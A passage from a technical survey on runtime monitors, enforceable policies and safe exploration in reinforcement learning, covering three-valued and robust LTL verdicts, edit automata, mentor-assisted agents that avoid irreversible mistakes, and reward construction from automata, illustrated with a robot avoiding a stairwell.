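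Another response is to give the monitor more informative verdicts than "?". *What can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2010) considers requirements of the form "p is always true, or q is eventually true". For the robot, this could be "the battery never runs low, or the robot eventually docks". Suppose the robot hasn't docked in either of two logs, each two steps long, and its battery stays charged in the first but runs low at the second step in the other. A three-valued monitor outputs "?" for both, but if the robot then stopped for good, it would have met the requirement only in the first log. Falcone and colleagues therefore prefer verdicts that also record whether the requirement is currently true or currently false. A verdict of "currently false" doesn't mean the requirement has been violated, since a robot with a low battery also gets this verdict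 while it is on its way to the dock.

Mascle, Neider and colleagues, in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, use robust LTL, a version of the logic with degrees of violation. For "the drone is always in stable flight", the verdict consists of four parts, which say whether the drone is stable

- at every step,
- at all but finitely many steps,
- at infinitely many steps,
- at one step or more.

Each part of the output can be 1, 0 or "?". Before takeoff the monitor outputs ????. If the wind makes the takeoff shaky, the output becomes 0???, because the drone can no longer be stable at every step. Once it stabilises, the output is 0??1. An ordinary monitor would output "false" during takeoff and stay at "false" from then on.

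Mascle and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 97 specifications. All were monitorable in the robust sense, including the 43 that were not monitorable in ordinary LTL, and the largest monitor had eight states. In 76 cases the robust monitor had more distinct outputs than the ordinary one.

The improvement from 56% to 100% sounds better than it is. In robust LTL, a formula is monitorable if after every prefix at least one of its four parts is settled or can still be settled. For G F dock, the first three parts are all equivalent to G F dock, and the fourth is F dock. The output is ???? until the robot first docks and ???1 forever after. The robust monitor can therefore confirm only the weaker requirement that the robot docks at least once. If the robot never docks again, neither the robust monitor nor the ordinary one reports a violation. The negation of G F dock is not monitorable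 even in the robust sense, since its output is always ????.

### Monitors that can halt a program

When a monitor detects a violation of G not stairs, the robot is already in the stairwell. To prevent the fall, the monitor has to intervene one step earlier.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asks what a monitor can enforce if it sees each step of a program just before it happens and can either allow the step or halt the program. Firewalls and most operating system protection mechanisms work this way. Such a monitor can enforce, for example, the policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. It records whether the program has read a file and, if so, halts the program when it next tries to send a message.

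Schneider argues that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. Executions may be finite here, because the monitor can cut them short. P(σ) means that the policy accepts the execution σ.

1. The monitor sees only one execution, so the policy has to judge each execution by itself. This already excludes some security policies. Whether information flows from a variable x to a variable y, for instance, depends on the values that y would have had in other executions.
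2. The monitor can't see the future, and the program might stop at any moment. If P rejects the finite execution τ, the monitor must not let τ happen, even if the program would have gone on to do something that makes up for it. So if P rejects τ, it must also reject τσ for every σ.
3. The monitor has to act after finitely many steps. So if P rejects σ, it must reject some finite prefix of σ.

The third condition implies that every rejected execution has a rejected finite prefix, and the second implies that every continuation of that prefix is also rejected. Together, these two properties define a safety property.

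To enforce F dock, the monitor would have to halt, after finitely many steps, any robot that would otherwise circle the hallway forever. But at each of those steps the robot could still dock later, and halting it in the hallway ensures that it never does.

Halting a program never violates a safety property that held until then, so such monitors are easy to combine. If two of them watch the same program, together they enforce both policies. For the same reason, a monitor can enforce a policy by enforcing a stricter one, though this forbids some acceptable behaviour. In the extreme case, a monitor that never lets the robot leave its starting tile enforces G not stairs.

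Schneider's example of a policy that a monitor cannot enforce is availability, understood as "nobody has to wait forever for a resource". Adding a maximum waiting time makes it a safety property.

### Monitors that can suppress and insert actions

Many real monitors can do more than halt a program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker study monitors they call edit automata, which can also suppress an action the program attempts or insert one it didn't attempt. (This Bauer is Lujo Bauer, not the Andreas Bauer of the three verdicts.)

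They require a monitor to be sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if what the outside world observes always satisfies the property. It is transparent if it leaves the program's behaviour unchanged whenever that behaviour already satisfies the property. The monitor that keeps the robot on its starting tile is sound but not transparent. Monitors that can only halt the program can meet both requirements for exactly those safety properties that a computer can check and that an execution with no actions satisfies.

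Edit automata can enforce more properties by holding back a program's actions while the program continues as if they had taken effect. When the held-back actions complete an acceptable sequence, the automaton releases them all. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

Suppose a policy requires any program that acts to eventually perform an audit. This is a liveness property, since an audit can always be appended to the actions so far. The monitor holds back every action until the program performs the audit, then releases the whole sequence and lets all later actions through. If the program never performs the audit, no actions reach the outside world, which the policy allows. The monitor ensures that nothing takes effect without an audit, but it doesn't make the program perform one.

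This method works for any checkable property that allows the empty execution and satisfies the following condition, which Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal:

an infinite execution σ satisfies P ⇔ infinitely many finite prefixes of σ satisfy P.

The monitor has infinitely many opportunities to release the actions it holds during an acceptable execution, so it eventually releases all of them. If the execution is unacceptable, these opportunities stop at some point, and the monitor permanently withholds every action after its last release.

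The condition has the same form as Manna and Pnueli's recurrence properties, which require that infinitely many prefixes of a run belong to a given set. It covers all safety properties and some liveness properties. G F dock satisfies it if a finite execution counts as acceptable when it is empty or ends on the dock.

The monitor still cannot enforce some liveness properties. Suppose a program must eventually close every resource it opens. It opens resources 1 and 2, closes 1, opens 3, closes 2, opens 4, closes 3, and so on. It closes every resource eventually, but after its first action at least one is always open. The monitor can therefore never safely release the actions it is holding, because the program might stop at that point and leave a resource open. The same problem arises with "every request is eventually served" when requests overlap.

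Holding actions back also requires that nothing outside the system depends on them in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email. A monitor can't pretend to send it, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it, because no reply will come. A robot's movements have the same problem, since what the robot sees next depends on whether its wheels have turned. An edit automaton could check a planned route before the robot sets off, but it couldn't hold back the robot's movements while waiting to see what follows from them.

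### Actions that a monitor can only observe

Schneider had already noted that a monitor can't enforce every safety property. To work out which ones it can enforce, Basin, Jugé and colleagues divide actions into two kinds in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012). The monitor can prevent controllable actions by halting the system, but it can only observe the others, such as the tick of a clock.

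They compare two policies:

- After a failed login, there is no further login for at least 3 time units.
- After every request, a delivery follows within 3 time units, unless the system stops in the meantime.

Both are safety properties, but the monitor can enforce only the login policy, which it does by blocking logins until enough time has passed. Under the delivery policy, a request followed by three ticks is not yet a violation, because the delivery could still come. A fourth tick without a delivery violates the policy, and the monitor can't prevent that tick. It could have blocked the request itself, but that would have interfered with a system that was going to deliver on time.

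Basin and colleagues therefore adjust the definition of safety to require that every violating run has a bad prefix that does not end in an action the monitor can only observe. They prove that a monitor can enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property in this sense, the empty run satisfies it, and a computer can decide which prefixes still have an acceptable continuation. For policies written in LTL, checking enforceability is PSPACE-complete.

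The distinction matters even for G not stairs. Suppose driving forward on a wet tile next to the stairwell sometimes makes the robot slide sideways onto the stairs. The monitor can block the command "forward", but it can't block the slide. Until the slide, the robot has done nothing irreparable, since it could have moved ahead instead. The monitor therefore can't enforce G not stairs without also blocking some harmless drives. It can enforce a stricter rule, "never drive forward on a wet tile next to the stairwell", but whoever writes this rule has to know where the stairwell is and how wet tiles behave.

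### Monitors that know the environment

Knowledge of the environment also helps with detection. If the robot falls down the stairwell before it has docked, the monitor for F dock still outputs "?", even though the floor plan shows that the robot can't reach the dock from there.

Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (2019), build this knowledge into the monitor. They combine the automata for the formula and its negation with a model of the system, so that the monitor considers only continuations that the model permits. It has four possible outputs:

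- true under the assumption, if all runs of the model that match the observations satisfy the formula;
- false under the assumption, if all of them violate it;
- unknown, if some satisfy it and some violate it;
- out of model, if no run of the model matches the observations.

The table shows how this changes the verdicts on F dock when the robot spends two steps in the hallway, falls, and then is back in the hallway because someone carried it upstairs. The model includes the floor plan but not the possibility of someone carrying the robot.

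| Monitor for F dock | hallway | hallway | stairs | hallway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without a model | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| with the floor plan | ? | ? | false | out of model |

The verdict "false" was correct for the model but wrong for the actual building, where the robot can still dock. The next observation showed that the model was incomplete. The verdict is only reliable if the model is accurate, and if nobody had carried the robot upstairs during the log, nothing in the log would have contradicted the model.

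If the environment has finitely many states, a computer can find all the dead ends for F dock by working backwards. It starts with the set of dock states and repeatedly adds every state from which some action has a positive probability of leading into the set, until there are none left to add. The states outside the final set are the dead ends. This method requires knowing only which transition probabilities are zero.

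Because the robot can't leave the stairwell, it can reach the dock only if it does so before any fall. F dock and (not stairs) U dock therefore hold of exactly the same runs once the floor plan is fixed. Only (not stairs) U dock has bad prefixes on its own, but the floor plan gives F dock the same ones. Any fall also violates G F dock, even after many visits to the dock. An ordinary monitor never gives a verdict on G F dock, but one with the floor plan outputs "false" as soon as the robot falls.

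Safety and liveness can both be defined relative to an environment. Relative liveness, which is Lamport's machine closure, means that every prefix the environment permits can be extended to a permitted execution that satisfies the property.

A property is a safety property relative to an environment if every violating run that the environment permits has a prefix after which the environment permits no satisfying continuation. Suppose the robot stands on a conveyor belt that carries it either to the dock or into the stairwell within ten steps. Every run that violates F dock then contains a fall into the stairwell, after which the robot cannot dock. F dock is therefore a safety property relative to the belt, and the monitor detects every failure.

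In an ordinary hallway, the robot can also fail by driving in circles forever. A monitor that knows the floor plan can't detect this failure, because the robot can still reach the dock at every step. The monitor can detect a liveness failure only when the robot enters a state from which it can no longer reach the dock.

Models can also allow positive verdicts. If the robot enters a one-way ramp that carries it to the dock, the monitor can conclude that F dock is true before the robot arrives. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) gives a similar example with an incomplete log. Because the log may have missed a forbidden event, the monitor can never determine without assumptions whether one occurred before time 20. An assumption about how the system behaves lets it conclude at time 16 that the property is true.

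If a learning agent has no floor plan, a log that ends with a thousand steps in the stairwell doesn't prove that the stairwell is a dead end, because there may be an exit the agent hasn't found.

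## From 2012: exploration when mistakes are permanent and when success may come late

A learning robot without a floor plan can only find out where an action leads by taking it. If a step leads into the stairwell, the robot learns this by falling, which permanently violates G not stairs. The robot also has to push a door to learn whether it can open. A failed push does no lasting harm, but it doesn't show that the door can't open, since the next push might succeed.

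### Three thousand crossings

Suppose the robot has to cross a wet tile beside the stairwell, and each crossing has the same unknown probability p of a fall, independently of the others. Its owner wants to be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000. If p were 1 in 1,000 or higher, the probability of n crossings without a fall would be at most 0.999ⁿ. This drops below 0.05 at n = 2,995, so the owner needs about 3,000 crossings without a fall. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons of the general rule that if a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is 3/n, for n above 30.

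The robot may fall on any of those crossings. If p is exactly 1 in 1,000, it falls before the end of the test with probability 95%. If p is 1 in 10,000, ten times lower than the owner requires, it still falls with probability 26%. Passing the test also proves little about future crossings. The record is compatible with a risk per crossing just under 3/n, and at that risk the probability of another n crossings without a fall is only about 5%.

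Information from before the test helps a great deal here. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends priors that encode such information, partly because priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting estimates. After ten crossings without a fall, the estimated risk of a fall on the next crossing is 8% with a uniform prior on p and 5% with the Jeffreys prior, another common default. Records of the same wheels on the same flooring would be more useful to the owner than either of these priors.

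### A door that may never open

Now suppose a door stands between the robot and the dock, and each push opens it with an unknown probability q, again independently. The robot starts out thinking that the door is locked (q = 0) with probability 1/2. If it isn't locked, all values of q between 0 and 1 are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, after n failed pushes,

- the probability that the door can open at all is 1/(n + 2);
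- the probability that the next push opens it is 1/(n + 2)².

After 98 failures these are 1% and 0.01%, and neither ever reaches 0. If each push opens the door with probability q, a robot that gives up after N pushes has probability (1 − q)ᴺ of abandoning a door that could have opened, and no choice of N makes this small for every q above 0. A robot that never gives up gets through with probability 1 whenever q is above 0. If there are two doors, it can alternate between them, so that each gets infinitely many pushes.

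An agent that maximises discounted reward may give up anyway. In an example from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020), one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. The other gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. Suppose a Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.9 tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. It then assigns a probability of 1/103 to the action ever giving a reward. That is too low to justify another try, so the agent never tries the action again, even if the rewards would have started at step 200.

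Learners that don't give up can have the opposite problem and waste time trying to reach states that they can't reach. Many exploration algorithms are optimistic, meaning that they assign the highest possible reward to states they have never visited, which encourages the agent to visit them. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, point out that many of these states may be impossible to reach. In Mountain-Car, for example, the usual state space includes combinations of position and speed that the car can't physically attain. An optimistic learner keeps trying to reach them, so its regret, the reward it loses compared with an optimal policy, grows linearly. This means that its average loss per step doesn't shrink to zero.

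The learner can't tell an unreachable state from one it hasn't reached yet. Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, TUCRL, therefore makes a guess that it later revises. At time t, in an environment with S states and A actions, it treats an action as unable to lead anywhere new once it has tried that action more than about √(t/SA) times without reaching a new state. With 10 states and 4 actions, this allows about 10 tries by step 4,000 and about 100 by step 400,000. TUCRL's regret after T steps grows roughly as √T, so its average loss per step goes to 0.

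TUCRL doesn't need to know in advance which states are reachable, but its guarantee assumes that the agent can get back to its starting state from every state it can reach. The guarantee therefore applies in a building where locked doors make some rooms unreachable, but not in one where the agent could fall down an open stairwell and be unable to return.

### Infinitely many visits

Persistence is also a condition in the standard convergence theorems of reinforcement learning. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, estimates the return for every pair of a state and an action, assuming the agent takes that action in that state and acts optimally afterwards. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh proved in 1994 that these estimates converge to the true values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and shrinks its updates at a suitable rate, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning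 with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* recounts. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same condition for SARSA, a related algorithm, and explains that SARSA updates the estimate for a pair only when the agent visits that pair.

An agent can meet the condition and still eventually choose good actions almost all the time. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that SARSA converges with policies that are "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. Such a policy explores less and less often but never stops exploring. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still states the condition in this form.

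In LTL, the condition is a list of recurrence properties, one formula G F (s, a) for each state s and action a. One of these pairs is the tile beside the stairwell and the sideways step into the stairwell. Suppose that on its nth visit to this tile, the robot explores with probability 1/n, choosing one of four directions at random, and otherwise drives on safely. The probability that it has not yet stepped into the stairwell is 26% after 100 visits and 8% after 10,000, and it approaches 0 as the visits continue. If the robot explores with probability 1/n² instead, it has a 64% chance of never taking that step, even over infinitely many visits. But it then explores only finitely often, so the convergence theorem no longer applies.

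In a building with a dead end, no run can meet the full condition. If the robot never falls, it never tries the step into the stairwell, and if it does fall, it never again tries anything in the hallway. The MAXQ paper's definition of GLIE is weaker, because it covers only states that the agent visits infinitely often. A robot that stays at the bottom of the stairwell, trying all its actions forever, meets that definition.

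Theorists usually avoid the problem by assumption. *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* (2019) derives infinite exploration from the assumption that the MDP is communicating, meaning that every state can be reached from every other under some policy. Other theorists let the agent learn in episodes that end with a reset. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that most methods with performance guarantees either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training.

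### Why curiosity ends badly

Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that an agent that has to cope with every environment a computer could simulate can't avoid the conflict by skipping some experiments, even if it only has to perform well eventually. They consider asymptotically optimal agents, meaning that in each such environment, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy approaches the best value still attainable from its current position. This standard is so lenient that an agent in a trap meets it, because no policy could do better from there.

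They also assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only finitely often, although the situation in which it could start the plan keeps recurring. The plan might be to walk straight ahead from the tile beside the stairwell.
2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the agent has tried the plan one more time, and then pays the maximum reward forever.
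3. The agent would behave the same way in that environment, so it would miss the maximum reward forever. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal.
4. So an asymptotically optimal agent carries out every such plan infinitely often. If a plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to 0.

The theorem covers any event, not only destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, which roughly means that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about. If the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer bring it about "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities to reach that point. The label fits less well when the event is a single hazard,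 since a locked gate across the stairwell makes a fall inaccessible without incapacitating the robot.

The argument also assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance. Step 2 fails if a robot's designers have built in the knowledge that no stairwell leads to endless reward. The theorem also doesn't apply to the agent in the payment example, which isn't asymptotically optimal because it stops exploring when the prospects look poor and so sometimes misses a reward.

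### Going only where return remains possible

An agent with some prior knowledge can explore more selectively. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give it a belief, which is a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. They then restrict it to policies that probably keep a way home open. Suppose somebody recalls the agent at a random time T. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

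P(the return policy brings the agent home from where it is at time T) ≥ δ,

where the probability also averages over the agent's belief about the environment.

A single return policy has to work across the possible environments. For example, the robot might be able to go through a one-way door into a room with two exits, one of which leads home. Going in is unsafe if the robot doesn't know which exit to take and can't undo a wrong choice, even if it is certain that one of them leads home. Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of forbidden states and actions isn't enough to define this kind of safety, because the same action can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one.

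Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely. Moldovan and Abbeel impose a stricter condition that can be checked efficiently. It rules out some safe policies but admits no unsafe ones. In one of their grid worlds, an agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. Moving east is safe with probability 0.8, because only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. Under the stricter condition, the estimated risk doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

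They also simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could get stuck in craters. The table shows how much each explorer reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as the drop in entropy.

| Required safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| none (ordinary exploration) | 3,214 |
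| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The ordinary explorer learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the constrained explorers, those allowed to take more risk learned more. At a safety level of 1.0, the rover could not explore at all.

The rover's initial belief came from height maps made by a spacecraft in orbit. Without these maps, it would have had no basis for rating one slope safer than another. The level δ also doesn't limit the risk of a whole mission. The algorithm replans after every step, using the same δ and treating the current state as the new home, so small risks can add up.

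*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) builds on this work with an agent that starts from a set of states known to be safe and expands it. The agent tries an action only once its observations of nearby states imply that the action is safe. This too requires outside knowledge of the initial set and of how similar nearby states are.

### Asking a mentor

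If nobody can write the knowledge down in advance, the agent can ask for it when needed. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all its exploration to a mentor, such as a human operator. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over goes to 0 and that, in the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor. Mentee may still enter a trap when it acts on its own, because it may generalise badly from what it has seen.

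Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell held a permanent trap with probability 0.2. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee gave control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor. It also beat three agents designed to be asymptotically optimal, which explored until they fell into traps.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, bound the probability of catastrophe directly, where a catastrophe is any irreparable error. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. If μₜ is the probability that its action at step t avoids catastrophe, the product μ₁μ₂…μ_T is the probability that it avoids catastrophe throughout. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, and Plaut and colleagues require the total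 regret to vanish as T grows. Ordinary learning theory requires only the average loss per step to vanish, a standard that an agent might meet even if it made a thousand irreparable errors in a million steps.

The agent can transfer advice between similar inputs. If it follows the mentor's advice for input x′ when the actual input is x, its probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

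This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks goes to 0, its worst-case regret goes to 1, even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe. Their proof divides the inputs into many sections, and the right action may differ between sections. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and at most 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess between two actions in at least 9,000 sections. A wrong guess raises the risk of catastrophe on that step by at most 1 in 20,000, but the agent makes hundreds of thousands of wrong guesses, so its probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout is well below 1 in 10,000.

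The positive result requires that the mentor's policy belong to a known class of limited complexity, measured by d. Either the class must be learnable even when an adversary picks the inputs, or the inputs must be sufficiently spread out, as measured by σ. The agent follows a standard learning algorithm on familiar inputs and asks the mentor about unfamiliar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this method to MDPs with dead ends and no resets, where the agent also has to earn reward. It compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same state, so entering a dead end early counts against the agent at every later step.

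The table gives the bounds for spread-out inputs, up to constant factors. n is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input, and D is the largest distance between any two inputs.

| | Avoiding catastrophe (2024) | Earning reward in an MDP (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Regret after T steps | (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T | L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ) |
| Expected number of questions | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ]) |

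Total regret goes to 0 in the 2024 result, while in the 2025 result it may grow but the average per step goes to 0. In both, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help also goes to 0, so the agent becomes nearly self-sufficient.

This can take a very long time. If we ignore everything but the power of T, the 2025 bound allows questions on about 3% of a million steps when n = 1, but on 53% when n = 10. Reaching 1% with n = 10 would take 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, and it inherits the mentor's faults, because the guarantees only compare the agent with the mentor.

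*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a related agent whose safety depends on its mentors never causing the bad event, even when they take over in a situation that other policies created. This agent doesn't distinguish good novelties from bad ones, so it also misses some harmless actions.

Without a mentor, an agent could do nothing when an input looks unfamiliar. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies agents that choose between abstaining, which is always safe, and following a fixed policy, which may cause a loss of any size. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would help, and it can't make its average loss approach zero.

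### What resets and simulators change

To keep a safety property while it learns, an agent needs knowledge that it didn't gain from its own trials. This knowledge can come from a prior, a set of safe states, a mentor, or a shield, which uses a model of the environment to block dangerous actions. To satisfy a liveness property, the agent has to keep trying and be able to recover from each failed attempt.

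Resets and simulators remove much of this conflict. In a simulator, the robot can make 3,000 crossings in minutes, and a fall requires only a reset. Resets also make the environment communicating in effect, since the robot can start again from anywhere, including the bottom of the stairwell. The infinite-visits condition can then be met, and G not stairs only has to hold after training.

But a simulator only contains the hazards that its builders put in, so it is a form of outside knowledge. If the simulated tiles have more grip than the real ones, even a million simulated crossings put no limit on the real risk. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet new situations after deployment, where learned behaviour is often unpredictable. A real-world reset also undoes less than a simulated one, since carrying the robot back upstairs doesn't heal a person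 it fell on.

Resets can also prevent a late success. If the door only opens after 500 pushes in a row, a robot that returns to its starting tile every 200 steps will never open it, no matter how many episodes it gets. Fruit and colleagues note that unreachable states cause no trouble when the horizon is fixed and known, because the agent explores only what it can reach in that time. This also means that the robot never learns what is behind the door.

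## 2014 to 2022: turning each kind of property into rewards

The robot can fall as often as necessary in a simulator, but it learns nothing from a fall that leaves its reward unchanged, so its owner has to turn the requirements into rewards and penalties. The obvious scheme misstates both requirements. It gives the robot a reward of 1 when it first reaches the dock and a penalty of 1 when it first enters the stairwell, and the learner discounts both.

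### Late successes and late failures

Take F dock first. Suppose two routes lead to the dock. The short one takes 1 step, but with probability 0.1 the robot ends up in a dead end instead. The detour takes 20 steps and always succeeds. With a discount factor of 0.99, the routes compare as follows:

| Route | Probability of reaching the dock | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| short | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 |
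| detour | 1 | 0.99²⁰ = 0.818 |

The learner picks the short route, although the detour has the higher satisfaction probability. It picks the detour only when the discount factor is above about 0.9945, or above 0.9995 if the detour takes 200 steps. Somebody has to choose the discount factor before the robot has explored the building, when nobody knows how long the detour is. An owner who minds the delay could write a deadline into the requirement, but F dock has none.

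If the dead end is the stairwell, the penalty for falling helps somewhat. It lowers the score of the short route to 0.792, so the 20-step detour now scores higher than the short route, but a 24-step detour still scores lower. A penalty above 9 would make the short route worse than any detour, but it would also make the robot stay where it is in a building where the short route is the only one.

For G not stairs, discounting causes the opposite error, making a late failure look like a success. A policy that is certain to fall at step 500 has an expected penalty of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.0066. A policy that falls at step 1 with probability 0.05, and otherwise never, has an expected penalty of 0.0495. The learner therefore prefers the first policy, which satisfies the property with probability 0, to the second, which satisfies it with probability 0.95.

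### A return that is settled after 917 steps

Both errors have the same cause. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything from step t onward adds at most

γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + γᵗ⁺² + … = γᵗ/(1 − γ)

to the return. For γ = 0.99, this drops below 0.01 at t = 917. Two runs that agree on their first 917 steps therefore have returns within 0.01 of each other, even if one of them reaches the dock at step 1,000 and the other never does.

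The runs uₖ, which dock after k steps and converge to a run that never docks, also illustrate this. Their returns shrink smoothly to 0 as k grows, but F dock is true of every uₖ and false of the limit run, a jump that no discounted return can reproduce.

Since at least 2013, researchers have extended parts of the theory of safety and liveness from yes-or-no properties to numbers and other values. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, give a general version, which builds on *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) by Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç. A quantitative property assigns a value to every run, and an observer of prefixes tries to refute guesses about this value:

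- The property is safe if a finite prefix refutes every wrong guess of the form "the value is at least v".
- It is co-safe if a finite prefix refutes every wrong guess of the form "the value is at most v".

For a system that answers requests, the shortest response time is safe, because one quick answer refutes the guess that all answers take at least 10 ticks. The longest response time is co-safe, because one slow answer refutes the guess that all answers take at most 10. No prefix refutes any guess about the long-run average response time, since later answers can still move the average anywhere. Boker and colleagues classify the average as both live and co-live.

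A discounted return is both safe and co-safe. If the robot has collected x after t steps, its final return lies between x and x + γᵗ/(1 − γ), and this interval shrinks until it excludes any wrong guess about the return. Boker and colleagues prove that a real-valued property is both safe and co-safe exactly when it is discounting, meaning that a long enough prefix determines its value to any desired precision. The yes-or-no counterparts of discounting properties are the finitary properties, such as "reach the dock within 100 steps".

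The decomposition theorem also carries over: every quantitative property is the minimum of a safe one and a live one. This split is trivial for a discounted return, which is already safe. The return that the agent maximises therefore has no real liveness part, and any liveness has to come from how somebody constructs the rewards.

### Running the environment in step with an automaton

From 2014 onward, researchers mostly constructed such rewards with automata. The method has four steps:

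1. Translate the LTL formula into an automaton that reads the labels of a run.
2. Combine the environment and the automaton into a product MDP.
3. Attach rewards to the transitions that the automaton marks.
4. Run an ordinary learning algorithm, such as Q-learning, on the product.

A Büchi automaton with two states is enough for the requirement (G not stairs) and (G F dock). It starts in "intact" and moves permanently to "fallen" when it reads a label that contains "stairs". A transition is marked if the automaton reads "dock" while staying in "intact". A run satisfies the requirement if and only if the automaton takes marked transitions infinitely often.

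A state of the product is a pair (s, q), where s is the robot's situation and q is the automaton's state. If L(s) is the label of s, and δ(q, L(s)) is the state to which the automaton moves when it reads this label in state q, then action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability

P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s)), and 0 otherwise.

Training on the product does not require knowing P. The robot takes a real or simulated step, and a short program reads the label and updates q. Because q records what has happened so far, a policy that depends only on the current pair (s, q) can perform tasks that would require memory in the original building, such as visiting the kitchen before the dock.

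In the product, every LTL requirement, including safety, guarantee and persistence properties, becomes a recurrence property, which requires the agent to take marked transitions infinitely often. The remaining problem is to find rewards for this recurrence property.

### Rabin automata and two counterexamples

A deterministic Büchi automaton, which has only one possible move for each label, can't express every LTL formula. It fails for F G dock, because it would have to recognise when the robot has reached the dock and will never leave again.

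In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) instead used deterministic Rabin automata, which can express every LTL formula. Such an automaton has one or more pairs, each made up of a good set and a bad set of states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. Sadigh and colleagues gave a positive reward for good states and a negative reward for bad states. Each pair has its own reward function, so the learner trains once per pair, and the owner then checks the resulting policies and keeps one that passes.

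Their theorem stated that if some policy satisfies a requirement with probability 1, then for at least one pair, a high enough discount factor and a severe enough penalty would make every optimal policy do so too. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) refuted this with two small examples in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

The first example has two pairs. Here it is adapted to the robot, with the probabilities set to 1/2. The robot must settle forever in either the kitchen or the office, without ever entering the stairwell. From the hallway, the action "go" takes it to the kitchen or the office with equal probability. From either room, "go" takes it back to the hallway or into the stairwell, again with equal probability. The robot can also rest where it is. Going once and then resting satisfies the requirement with probability 1.

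But one reward function covers only the kitchen and the other only the office. Under the kitchen rewards, a robot that lands in the office does best to leave and try again, reaching the kitchen with probability 2/3 and falling with probability 1/3. Under the office rewards, it does best to leave the kitchen and try for the office, with the same probabilities of success and falling, so neither training run finds the policy that always succeeds.

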